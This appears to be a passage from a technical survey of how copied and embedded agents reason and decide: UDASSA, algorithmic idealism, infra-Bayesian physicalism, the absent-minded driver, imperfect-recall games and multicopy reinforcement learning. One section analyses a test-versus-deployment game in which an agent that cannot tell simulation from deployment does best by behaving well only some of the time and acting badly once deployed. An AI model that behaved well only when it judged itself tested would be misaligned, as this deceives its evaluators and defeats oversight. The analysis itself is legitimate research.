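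Hutter notes that using only the shortest program can occasionally lead to bad predictions, and he mentions that one could instead keep every theory that fits and give shorter ones more weight. Doing this with observer programs gives the agent a probability for each colour.

### Weighting every way of finding an observer

The proposal that goes by the name UDASSA, which originated with Wei Dai, uses weights of this kind. The name stands for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". It treats the agent's present experience as a random draw from all possible observer-moments, where an observer-moment is everything an agent remembers and perceives at one instant. The weight of an observer-moment $x$ is its algorithmic probability, which is the probability that a universal computer $U$ outputs $x$ if coin tosses determine its program:

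$$m(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Many programs that produce $x$ consist of a world program and an address in that world, as in Hutter's theory, but now all of them contribute to the sum.

In the copying test, both observer-moments belong to the same world, so the length of the world program cancels out. Only the addresses matter. If each copy has one main address, then the probability of red depends on how much longer the address of the blue copy is:

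| Extra bits in the blue copy's address | Probability of red |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.999 |

When addresses are equally long, the result agrees with Elga's principle of indifference. Otherwise, two agents in the same world who can't tell their situations apart may get very different weights. If addresses are coordinates in space, a larger body gets more weight, because a body with twice the volume takes one bit less to point to, which doubles its weight. A general rule about simplicity therefore gives something close to Adlam's example of weighting copies by their body mass, which looked eccentric as a preference.

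If both copies see the same grey screen, two addresses lead to the same observer-moment, and the weight of that experience doubles. The probability the agent should assign to a coin landing heads then depends on the type of address. Suppose again that the environment makes the extra copy only on tails. If an address is a slot number of fixed length, the single agent on heads and the two agents on tails all have equal weight, so heads has probability one third, as thirders hold. If an address instead picks out one agent from those that exist, it needs no bits on heads and one bit on tails. Each agent on tails then has half the weight of the one on heads, so heads has probability one half, as halfers hold. Hutter mentions both kinds of address, numbered observers and space-time coordinates, but the difference is unimportant for his purposes because both are short.

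The main objection to UDASSA is that all these lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. Replacing one universal computer with another changes program lengths by at most a constant, whatever the data. In ordinary induction this does limited harm, because a long enough series of observations outweighs any fixed number of bits. Copies of an agent provide no such series. A one-bit difference between two addresses changes the answer from one half to two thirds, and a different universal computer could reverse which address is shorter. As in Freya's case, the agent could not correct its weights by repeating the experiment. So although UDASSA gives an exact formula for what to expect, the arbitrary choice of computer determines nearly all of the answer in this case.

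### Predicting from the agent's state alone

In Müller's algorithmic idealism, a hypothesis doesn't have to say where the agent is. The theory's first postulate is that an agent's *self state*, a pattern such as the contents of its memory, contains everything there is to know about the agent at a given moment, including what it can infer about its past and future. The agent is this pattern, so if the pattern exists in several places, they all realise the agent equally, and it has no single location to be uncertain about. The second postulate is that the agent's next self state is random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign given the present one.

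In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits $x$, and the next self state is $x$ with a 0 or a 1 added. The chance of each bit $b$ comes from $\mathbf{M}(b \mid x)$, the probability that a universal computer with random input outputs $b$ after it has output $x$. Solomonoff induction normally uses these probabilities to describe what a learner should believe about an unknown process, but Müller takes them to objectively determine the agent's future experience.

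Müller proves for the bit model that agents will usually seem to be in an external world, even though the theory doesn't assume one. In the long run, an agent can expect its experiences to look like the output of a simple probabilistic process. A simple process can still produce very complicated experiences, just as tossing a fair coin produces complicated sequences.

In the copying test, the agent's probability of seeing red depends only on its memory before the copy. Making more copies doesn't change this probability unless the agent learns about them, since that information then becomes part of its self state. But the theory probably doesn't give a number for this probability. Müller avoids choosing one universal computer by accepting only predictions that hold for all of them. If nothing in the agent's memory suggests a pattern in the colours, different universal computers can give different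 chances of red, so the theory makes no definite prediction. Its predictions are more definite when there is a long pattern to extend.

One such case is the agent in slot 1 of Orseau's universal environment, which has seen fifty 0s in a row. After $n$ identical bits, Solomonoff induction typically gives a different bit a probability of the order of $1/n$, so this agent should be nearly certain that it will see another 0. But the environment sends 0 to one copy of every agent and 1 to the other. If the agent gives 1 a probability of 0.02, the squared errors of its two copies add up to about 0.96, compared with 0.5 if it had given each bit a probability of one half. This is a poor prediction by the standard of accuracy that supported equal weights for copies.

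Müller would reject the standard because it treats the number of copies as relevant. He wants the number to be irrelevant because some models of the universe predict that random fluctuations will produce vastly more "Boltzmann brains" than ordinary brains. A Boltzmann brain is a chance arrangement of matter that works like a human brain for a moment, with false memories of a life on Earth. If every copy counts equally, someone who accepts such a model should expect to be a Boltzmann brain and to see the familiar world dissolve in the next instant. If only the self state matters, the person should expect the regularities in memory to continue, however many Boltzmann brains there are. Because Müller's theory ignores the number of copies, it gives a sensible answer in this case and a strange one in Orseau's environment. Anyone who wants to weight copies equally without worrying about Boltzmann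 brains needs some other way to distinguish the two cases.

The bit model rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to one, which removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as death. The theory therefore implies that there is always a next self state, even for the copy due to be deleted in the delayed-deletion environment. Müller accepts a version of this conclusion and holds that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the experience of those in it.

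Müller regards the bit model as preliminary because its self states can only grow, so an agent in it never forgets anything. That is true of Orseau's history-based agents but unrealistic for people. He calls this the erasure problem, and is looking for a version that allows forgetting and still supports the same theorems. The theory is also hard to test. It would be wrong if it didn't reproduce ordinary physics, but only private experiments could check its predictions about copying.

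### Asking which computations the world runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, keeps the external world but tries to locate the agent in it differently. The theory is motivated by an objection to *bridge rules*, which translate a physical description of the world into an agent's observations and translate the agent's actions back into physical events. Hutter's observer program does the first of these translations.

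Kosoy and Appel suspect that a full bridge rule takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics, which would be far more than the 111 bits for a person's position. Extra bits can also greatly slow an agent that learns by acting. If it has to guess a 20-bit password and learns only whether each guess was right, it may need about a million attempts. Bridge rules also make the descriptions of some foolish hypotheses too short. Covering a robot's camera with a towel is a complicated physical event, but in terms of observations it is "all pixels are black". An agent like AIXI therefore needs few extra bits to describe a world whose laws change permanently as soon as the agent's camera goes dark, and it will give that hypothesis too much weight.

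The alternative is to ask which computations the physical world carries out. The agent is a program $G$ that takes a history $h$ and returns an action. An agent with history $h$ exists in a world if that world computes $G(h)$, so no coordinates or slot numbers are needed. The theory does need a test for whether a world runs a given program. Roughly, a world runs a program if the world's state would be different if the program's output were different.

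This test makes sense only if the agent treats the outputs of programs as uncertain, even though they are mathematical facts. So a hypothesis is a joint belief about what programs output and what state the world is in. It is "infra-Bayesian" because it can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. The agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. A procedure called the *bridge transform* uses such a hypothesis to work out which facts about programs the physical world reflects.

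For example, suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1. If the output is 0, a lamp is on with probability 0.9, and if it is 1, the lamp is on with probability 0.3. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". The lamp could therefore behave independently of the program with probability at most 0.4, so the world runs the program with probability at least 0.6. The theory never gives an upper limit below 1, because a more detailed description of the lamp might reveal further effects of the program.

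In the copying test, the world computes $G$ both for the history that ends in red and for the one that ends in blue. The theory doesn't assign a probability to becoming one copy or the other. It needs only a rule for how good it is that both computations run. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel propose counting the copy that does best. If a copy's history stops early, the rule assumes the worst possible continuation. The following table compares what the copying step is worth under the different proposals, and adds a case in which 999 copies see blue:

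| Proposal | One copy sees red, one blue | One copy sees red, 999 blue | Effect of a second copy with identical experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau's copy-centred agent | 0.5 | 0.001 | The average stays the same |
| UDASSA, with equal addresses | 0.5 | 0.001 | The experience has twice the weight |
| Algorithmic idealism | Depends on the agent's memory | The same, if the agent's memory is the same | None |
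| Infra-Bayesian physicalism, selfish agent | 1 | 1 | None |

A second identical copy adds nothing in the last row because it performs a computation that the world already runs. Rapidly growing populations are no problem either, because the rule doesn't sum over copies and so has no such sum that could become infinite. In the delayed-deletion environment, the rule ignores the copy that will be deleted, since its short history is never the best. The agent should therefore copy itself whenever $R$ is greater than $R'$, as if it were making an ordinary move. For Orseau's copy-centred agent, the threshold for $R$ was $11R'$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

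In Orseau's universal environment, all possible histories occur whatever the agent does, so the agent's best-off copy does equally well under every policy. The hypothesis that the agent is in this environment therefore doesn't affect its decisions, as in Orseau's analysis. Hypotheses in which the agent never exists don't affect its decisions either, for a similar reason. This lets the agent favour theories that explain how it came to exist, which AIXI can't do because it assumes that it exists.

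### Why more computation can never be worse

Counting only the best-off copy is one of several choices the theory allows, but all of them must satisfy the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations never makes a world worse. For a selfish agent, this means that nothing is worse than death and that creating another copy never does harm, even if the copy's life is miserable.

The principle follows from how the theory handles uncertainty. The agent can establish that a program is running but never that one isn't, because some unnoticed physical detail might depend on it. The agent also judges every policy by the worst case. Suppose it preferred no room at all to a room where a copy suffers. In the worst case, every world already contains the computation for that room, hidden in some detail, so the agent couldn't rely on any action to prevent it, and its preference would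 not affect its choices.

Most people think that some lives are worse than no life, and would refuse to create a copy that would only suffer. Martin and colleagues' version of AIXI seeks death if all its rewards are negative, whereas an agent that obeys the monotonicity principle would choose any amount of suffering over certain deletion. Kosoy and Appel regard this as the strongest objection to their theory and consider several responses. One is that humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. Another is that the mathematics may be wrong, although the obvious way to remove the principle also removes the useful property that a more detailed description of the world always gives more information about what it computes. A third is that an agent can never be sure that death is the end, and if it gives some weight to an afterlife, death is no longer the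 worst possible outcome. The last is to accept the principle and its consequences.

The response about an afterlife makes the theory fit a person's ordinary wish to avoid a life of suffering only by giving that person a false, or at least unsupported, belief about what happens after death. A designer who wanted an agent to avoid creating miserable copies would have to give it the same belief, and the agent would then underestimate how final deletion is.

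## One policy acting through several copies

Orseau's theorems assume that copies can't affect one another. When copies share a result, such as the balance of one bank account, each has to consider what the others will do. Two copies with the same program and history follow the same policy, so whatever makes one act in a certain way also applies to the other. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea that an agent should treat its exact copies as entirely under its "logical control". An agent that accepts this chooses a policy for all its copies at once, while one that rejects it chooses only its own act and takes the other copies' acts as given. A story about a forgetful driver is the standard example of how these approaches can lead to different choices.

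### The absent-minded driver as two copies

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Game theorists call this absentmindedness, a form of imperfect recall in which someone may face the same situation twice without knowing it.

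The same problem arises if an environment copies an agent into slots 1 and 2 and shows both copies the same grey screen. The environment runs the copy in slot 1 first. If that copy exits, the payoff is 0 and the copy in slot 2 never runs. If it continues, the environment runs the copy in slot 2, which can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue for a payoff of 1. Both copies try to maximise this single payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a similar interpretation by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share interests and follow common instructions.

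To get 4, the copy in slot 1 must continue and the copy in slot 2 must exit. No deterministic policy can achieve this, because both copies would do the same thing, for a payoff of 0 or 1. But if each copy continues with probability $p$, the expected payoff is

$$U(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is $4/3$. A fair coin does almost as well, with 1.25.

Each copy needs to toss its own coin. If the agent tosses one coin before the copying and both copies act on the result, the expected payoff is only 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. A program has the same problem if the environment copies its random-number generator, because both copies then draw the same numbers.

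### Choosing a policy and choosing an act

Suppose the agent adopts the best policy, and one of its copies then sees the grey screen and reconsiders. The copy in slot 1 is certain to run, and the one in slot 2 runs with probability 2/3, so Orseau's formula gives a probability of 3/5 that the reconsidering copy is in slot 1 and 2/5 that it is in slot 2. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs consistent, because they match how often each case would occur if the agent played the game many times.

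The copy now considers continuing with some other probability $q$ from here on. If it is in slot 1, both copies will use $q$, for an expected payoff of $4q - 3q^2$. If it is in slot 2, the other copy has already continued, so the expected payoff is $4(1-q) + q$, or $4 - 3q$. The total is

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4q - 3q^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3q)$$

This is 1.6 for the original policy and rises to 1.8 at $q = 1/3$, so the copy wants to abandon the plan, even though its goal hasn't changed and it always knew that it would see a grey screen. The only policy that a copy would keep after this calculation is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected value of just 1.19 at the start.

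The review makes conflicting assumptions about the other copy. It assumes that a copy in slot 1 has a twin that will also switch to $q$, but that a copy in slot 2 has a twin that used the old policy. Using either assumption for both slots restores the original plan.

One option is for the copy to decide act by act, changing only its own choice and assuming that the other copy continues with probability 2/3. Exiting yields 0 in slot 1 and 4 in slot 2, so it is worth $\tfrac{2}{5} \times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth 2 in slot 1, where the other copy will exit a third of the time, and 1 in slot 2, for an average of $\tfrac{3}{5} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{5} \times 1 = 1.6$. The two acts are equally good, so the copy has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal policy always passes this test.

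The copy can instead compare policies, assuming that every copy with the same history uses $q$, including any that has already run. The expected payoff is then $4q - 3q^2$, as it was before the copying, so $q = 2/3$ is again the best choice.

Piccione and Rubinstein consider it obvious that the agent should commit to the original plan, but they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox or inconsistency, although planning and acting involve different considerations. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that one should describe the problem so that nobody faces two indistinguishable decisions in the same run. This is easy with copies, since each makes only one decision. But the copies still share a policy, so someone who describes them as separate agents has to decide whether a change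 in one implies a change in the other.

### Which beliefs fit which way of choosing

The beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5 come from counting every copy that runs, as a thirder would in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A double halfer would instead divide each run's probability among its copies. With the best policy, there is a 1/3 chance that only the copy in slot 1 runs and a 2/3 chance that both do, so a double halfer would assign a probability of 2/3 to slot 1 and 1/3 to slot 2.

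With these beliefs, an agent that decides act by act would value continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so it would depart from the best policy. The double halfer's beliefs do support the best policy if the agent decides policy by policy. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define both of the successful combinations. They pair thirder beliefs with causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, and double-halfer beliefs with evidential decision theory, which also treats the act as evidence of what the other copies do. Applying their definitions to the mismatched combinations as well gives the following results:

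| What the copy assumes it is changing | Beliefs | Probability of continuing | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own act | Thirder | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Only its own act | Double halfer | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| The policy of every copy | Thirder | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| The policy of every copy | Double halfer | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The losses are small here, but a mismatch can also lead an agent to accept bad bets. Suppose someone offers each copy in the earlier coin example, where only tails produces a second copy, a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A double halfer who decides act by act gives heads a probability of one half and accepts, expecting to gain 5 cents. But on tails both copies lose, so the agent as a whole loses 45 cents on average. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as a sort of "money pump".

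A thirder who decides act by act refuses the bet because tails is twice as probable as heads. A double halfer who decides policy by policy also refuses, because accepting would lose twice on tails. Each belief works well with the right decision rule, so an agent can't settle the dispute between one half and one third by looking for the belief that leads to better decisions.

### How hard it is to find a good policy

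The expected payoff in the driver's problem is a polynomial, and Tewolde and colleagues explain that this is true of every finite game of this kind. The variables are the probabilities the policy gives to each act, and the degree is at most the number of decisions in a single run. Tewolde and colleagues also show how to turn any polynomial into a game, so finding the best policy for a set of copies is as hard as maximising a polynomial.

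No known method can do this quickly in general. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of problems widely believed to have none. It remains NP-hard even if all of the agent's decisions look alike and no run has more than three moves, including chance moves. Fast methods do exist for a single agent that remembers everything.

An agent could instead look for a policy that it has no reason to change. It could check whether it would do better by changing a single act, or by changing what all its copies do in a single situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that the best policy passes both tests, and that every policy that passes the situation test also passes the act test. Some policies pass only the act test, as one of the games in the 2023 paper shows. In this game, the agent goes left, centre or right. If it goes left, it faces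 the same choice again without knowing that it is the second time. After going right, it presses X or Y. Going left, then right, then pressing X gives a payoff of 5, going right immediately and then pressing Y gives 1, and everything else gives 0.

| Policy | Expected payoff | Passes act by act | Passes situation by situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always centre; X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always right; Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
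| Left or right with equal probability; X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

An agent that always goes to the centre can't gain by changing a single act, because it needs two different acts in a row to win 5. To improve on "always right; Y", it would have to change both its direction and its button at once.

According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), the two tests differ only when there is absentmindedness. Several copies acting with the same history in one run create this condition. If other agents with different goals are involved, there may be no stable set of policies. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) gives examples with just two agents who have directly opposed interests and each choose between two options.

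A policy passes the act-by-act test exactly when no small change in its probabilities gives an improvement proportional to the size of the change. An agent can therefore search for one by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the probabilities in the direction that increases the payoff fastest. Finding such a policy very precisely is still hard in the worst case, but probably easier than finding one that passes the situation-by-situation test. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this is a reason to prefer the act-by-act approach, at least for some purposes. It seems a weak reason, because the policy that is easier to find may be "always centre", which earns nothing.

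More recently, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested search methods on 61 problems. Some of these involve a tester who runs an agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well. The agent can't tell a test from deployment. In a simple example, acting badly in deployment gives the agent 10 and acting well gives it 1, while acting badly in a test ends the game with 0. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5, up to two times. If the tester makes a separate random decision about each simulation, an agent that acts well with probability $g$ can expect

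$$U(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)(10 - 9g)$$

The first bracket is the probability of reaching deployment. The expected payoff is 1 for always acting well, 2 for always acting badly, and 2.43 for acting well about 55% of the time. Yet "always bad" passes the act-by-act test. If one copy acted well, the expected payoff would fall from 2 to 1.8, because the next copy would probably still fail its test. Gradient ascent that starts very close to "always bad" would therefore end there.

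The study compared Gurobi, a commercial program that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes, with several methods that search for policies passing the act-by-act test. One of these, regret matching, keeps a running total of how much better each act would have done than the current policy, and chooses acts in proportion to the positive totals. RM⁺ is a variant that resets negative totals to zero. AMSGrad is a form of gradient ascent that adapts its step sizes.

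| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient ascent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| RM⁺ | 90% | 70% |

Regret matching needed no tuning, whereas the figures for AMSGrad come from the best of 27 settings for each problem. On a simulation problem with about four million decision points and outcomes, RM⁺ took 7 minutes and gradient ascent took 45, and both reached the same payoff. Gurobi did not finish on problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes. Among the smaller problems that Gurobi solved and Tewolde and colleagues report individually, the faster methods found equally good policies. But on one random problem, RM⁺ stopped at a policy worth 0.65 although Gurobi had already found one worth 0.69, so RM⁺ can get stuck at a worse policy even on problems that weren't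 specially designed to cause this.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

All these methods start from a complete description of the game. A reinforcement learner learns only from the rewards that follow its actions, and these can be misleading if they also depend on its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on random days. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so careful driving looks good. But once many cars run the same careful policy, other drivers learn that they can cut these cars off, and careful driving becomes much slower.

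Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner tries every act often enough, any policy it settles on must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act the policy takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows this policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually estimate that another act is better and change its policy. They prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the environment's responses vary continuously with the policy.

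A ratifiable policy may be bad. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing 5. A predictor puts 10 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability that the agent's policy takes it alone, as would happen if the predictor decided by running a copy of the agent.

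Whatever the policy is, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking one. The learner therefore learns to always take both and gets 5, although a policy of always taking one would get 10. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which also discusses Newcomb's problem, holds that neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately captures the causal structure of the environment.

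If the predictor runs a copy, the result depends on whose choices the learner learns from. Bell and colleagues' learner records only the real agent's choice. If it also recorded the copy's choice, along with the payoff the real agent later received, taking one box would gain 10 when the copy did it and lose 5 when the real agent did it. The average advantage would be 2.5, so the same learning rule would lead the agent to take one box.

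The driver's problem works this way if both copies report their acts and the final payoff. When the policy continues with probability $p$, the average payoffs that follow each act are

$$\text{continue: } \frac{4-2p}{1+p}, \qquad \text{exit: } \frac{4p}{1+p}$$

They are equal only at $p = 2/3$, so the best policy is also the only ratifiable one. But some learners still can't reach it. For example, an ε-greedy learner never settles on a 2/3 chance of continuing, because it takes the act with the highest estimate except when it occasionally explores at random.

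Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can mix acts in stable long-run proportions only if each act would be equally good for an agent that always took it. Always continuing yields 1 and always exiting yields 0, so the agent can't settle into a stable mixture of the two. Another of their theorems rules out always exiting if the learner keeps exploring evenly. So if the proportions settle at all, the agent will continue nearly every time and get about 1, instead of the 4/3 it would get by mixing the two acts in the right proportion.

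A softmax learner can settle on a mixture of acts, because the probability it gives each act rises smoothly with the act's estimated value. Its "temperature", which controls how random its choices are, falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested a softmax learner on a version of "Death in Damascus", a problem in which Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The agent's reward is 10 if it escapes, 0 if it is caught in Damascus, and 5 if it is caught in Aleppo. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations with 20,000 or more runs at each cooling rate, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

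Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three acts, in which the only ratifiable policy chooses all three equally often, but any policy close to it produces rewards that push the learner further away. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles on it or any other policy in this problem. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the learner's own probabilities, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In five runs, the ε-greedy learner kept switching between rock, paper and scissors in longer and longer cycles.

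Even a learner that settles on a policy may choose the wrong one. Suppose two copies get 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing $b$ is ratifiable, because a copy that tried $a$ alone would get nothing. A learner that estimates the value of whole policies could directly compare the 2 from always choosing $a$ with the 1 from always choosing $b$. Bell and colleagues mention recent work on predicting reward as a function of the policy, but say it is not yet clear how practical this is.

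### Copying as an action

So far, the environment has decided when to make copies, but in *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023; revised for a workshop in 2025), the agent decides. Wireless networks of moving devices, where messages often get lost, inspired the work. Sending several copies of a message makes it more likely that one arrives, but each copy uses network resources, and only the first to arrive has any value.

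The agent therefore adds up the costs of all its copies but counts only the success of the best one. For example, suppose a copy has a 50% chance of success, success is worth 100, and each copy costs 10:

| Copies | Value if they succeed or fail independently | Value if they all succeed or fail together | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 55 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 20 | 40 |
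| 4 | 53.75 | 10 | 40 |

Three copies are best if their fates are independent, and one copy is best if they would all share the same fate. An agent that averaged over its copies, like Orseau's copy-centred agent, would value all these options equally.

Counting only the best copy also makes risky acts more attractive. Wolfe and colleagues compare a stable option, whose results are close to 10, with a noisy one that averages 5 but has a standard deviation of 30. The expected best results are:

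| Stable | Noisy | Two stable | One of each | Two noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 20 | 22 |

The noisy option is worse for one copy but better for two, because at least one of them is likely to do very well. In another example, one option always gives 100 and the other averages 70 but occasionally gives much more. Two copies do best by each taking a different option, which gives an expected best result of 116.

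To learn how many copies to make, the agent treats a set of acts $m$, one for each copy, as a single "multi-action". It splits the value of taking $m$ in state $s$ into two parts:

$$Q(s,m) = \sum_{a \in m} Q_c(s,a) + Q_o(s,m)$$

$Q_c$ is the expected cost, counted as negative reward. Because costs add up, the agent can learn a value for each act separately with ordinary Q-learning, which updates each estimate from the estimate for the next state. $Q_o$ is the expected success of the best copy. The agent has to learn this for each combination of acts, because it can't be worked out from the average result of each act. For example, two noisy options that each average 5 can have an expected best result of 22. To learn $Q_o$, the agent follows the copies until they finish and records the best result.

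With three possible acts and at most three copies, there are 3 cost values and 19 success values to learn in the state where the agent splits. After the split, each copy acts as if it were alone, so the agent doesn't need a value for every possible arrangement of copies. Wolfe and colleagues assume that the copies can't communicate and that chance will make their results different enough.

This simplification can lead copies to choose a worse combination of options, as the example with the stable and noisy options shows. Suppose the agent first makes two copies, and each copy then chooses an option. A copy that acts as if it were alone chooses the stable one, so together they can expect 11. If both had chosen the noisy one, they could have expected 22. The method finds the better combination only if the agent makes the choice at the moment of copying.

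Wolfe and colleagues also describe a problem called the shadowed equilibrium, in which a pair of acts has an expected best result of 117. Changing either act alone lowers this to 110 or 111, but changing both raises it to 127. An agent that improves one copy's act at a time would stay at 117. The multicopy method avoids this problem at a split by comparing whole combinations of acts.

### Crossing three bridges

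Wolfe and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with three bridges. Bridge A is short but narrow, bridge B is long but wide, and bridge C is in between. Each step carries a small penalty, and falling off carries a larger one. "Noise" is the probability that a step goes sideways instead of in the intended direction. At the start, the agent chooses which bridges to send copies across, using at most three copies. It trains for 7,500 attempts, then makes 500 test attempts without further learning.

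The comparison method also shares what it learns among the copies, but gives the reward for success only to the best copy. The value of each position then depends on what the other copies are doing, so the method has to learn separate values for every combination of bridges. The multicopy method did almost as well after 7,500 attempts as after 50,000. The comparison method learned more slowly, especially when noise was high.

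When the agent could send only one copy across each bridge, it sent one copy in total if there was no noise, and two or three as noise increased, provided that the penalty per step was small. When noise and the penalty were both high, it went back to sending one, because even three copies couldn't reliably get across. When several copies could use the same bridge, it usually sent three across bridge A, since one copy's fall didn't make another's more likely.

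In the last experiment, one randomly chosen bridge was broken in each attempt, and every copy on it failed. The multicopy agent now tended to use at least two different bridges. At high noise, its total reward was up to 12 times that of the comparison method, which often still sent all its copies across bridge A.

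## Agents that are computed by the environment they inhabit

Orseau's environments can move, copy or delete an agent, but as long as the agent exists, it has a working connection to the world. The environment sends an observation to the agent's slot, and a machine outside the environment computes an action and sends it back. The copies that Wolfe and colleagues sent across bridges had the same kind of connection until they fell off. Such a connection is an idealisation for a program on a real computer, because the computer is part of the world, and whatever can happen to other physical objects can also happen to the agent's memory, its processor, and the wires that carry its observations.

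### Why copies have no fixed inputs and outputs

*Embedded Agency* compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, a robot that is part of the world it acts on. Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the best presses. Emmy has no such function, because its actions and the hardware that chooses them are part of the world. Emmy is also smaller than the world, so it can't store even one complete hypothesis about it, let alone the infinitely many that AIXI compares.

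An environment that is much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, and *Embedded Agency* points out that the agent would then have no well-defined inputs and outputs. Suppose two identical robots with the same memories stand in different rooms. If "the agent" is the program they share, it has four arms and two cameras, which may send it different pictures at the same moment. If "the agent" is one of the robots, it has one camera, but whatever makes its program output "raise the left arm" also raises an arm in the other room. No single function maps one action to one observation in either case.

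The multi-slot framework avoids this by giving every slot its own input and output. An agent can lose its slot, but the slot's connection to the world never changes. To remove this last fixed connection, the agent has to be described without reference to any input or output channel.

### An agent written into the world's memory

Orseau and Ring move the agent into the environment in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, but an outside machine still runs the code. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which one it gets. If the environment can write anything into that program, it can include the observation there, and it can read the action from the proposal. Separate actions and observations are then redundant, so Orseau and Ring drop them from the formula.

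An agent whose code is exposed to its environment loses some guarantees. For any program, there is an environment that recognises it and gives it a reward of 0 at every step, while giving every other program a reward of 1. No reward-maximising agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. On the other hand, the agent can consider the possibility that engineers will replace its code with a faster version next week, which AIXI can't represent even in principle.

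In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. The agent is now just a string of bits, $\pi_1$ at the start, and the laws of the world determine what becomes of it. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{\prec t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{\prec t})\,\bigl[\,\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\,\bigr]$$

Here $\rho$ is a probability distribution over how the world develops, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1 that depends on all the strings so far, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1 over all time. The formula works like the ordinary value function, with the world's next string in place of an observation, but there is no action to maximise over. The only choice is the initial program:

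$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

Programmers make this choice before the agent starts running. Orseau and Ring remark that only whatever defines the initial program makes a genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment.

The limit $\tilde l$ is the greatest number of bits the programmers are willing to write. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long. With a limit of 1,000 bits there are roughly $2 \times 10^{301}$ candidates, so a best one exists, but there are too many to try them all. The limit applies only at the start, and the agent may later acquire more memory. The formula needs no limit on computing time, because the world keeps changing while the agent computes, and a program that takes too long to avoid a falling object already scores badly.

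The same approach deals with self-reference. An embedded agent changes the world by calculating the consequences of its actions, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. Orseau and Ring score entire programs by how well they do instead of solving this problem for the agent, and the best program reasons about itself only as far as that helps.

This setting allows many events that the multi-slot framework excludes. The environment can corrupt half of an agent's memory, merge two agents, restore an agent from last week's backup, or run one copy at half the speed of another. Copies can also interact, for example by talking, trading or fighting.

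### Finding an agent that has no fixed boundary

Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The agent begins as a square block of cells, some of which form a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small travelling patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial block is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and keeping it alive may require the agent to learn about its surroundings and dodge gliders.

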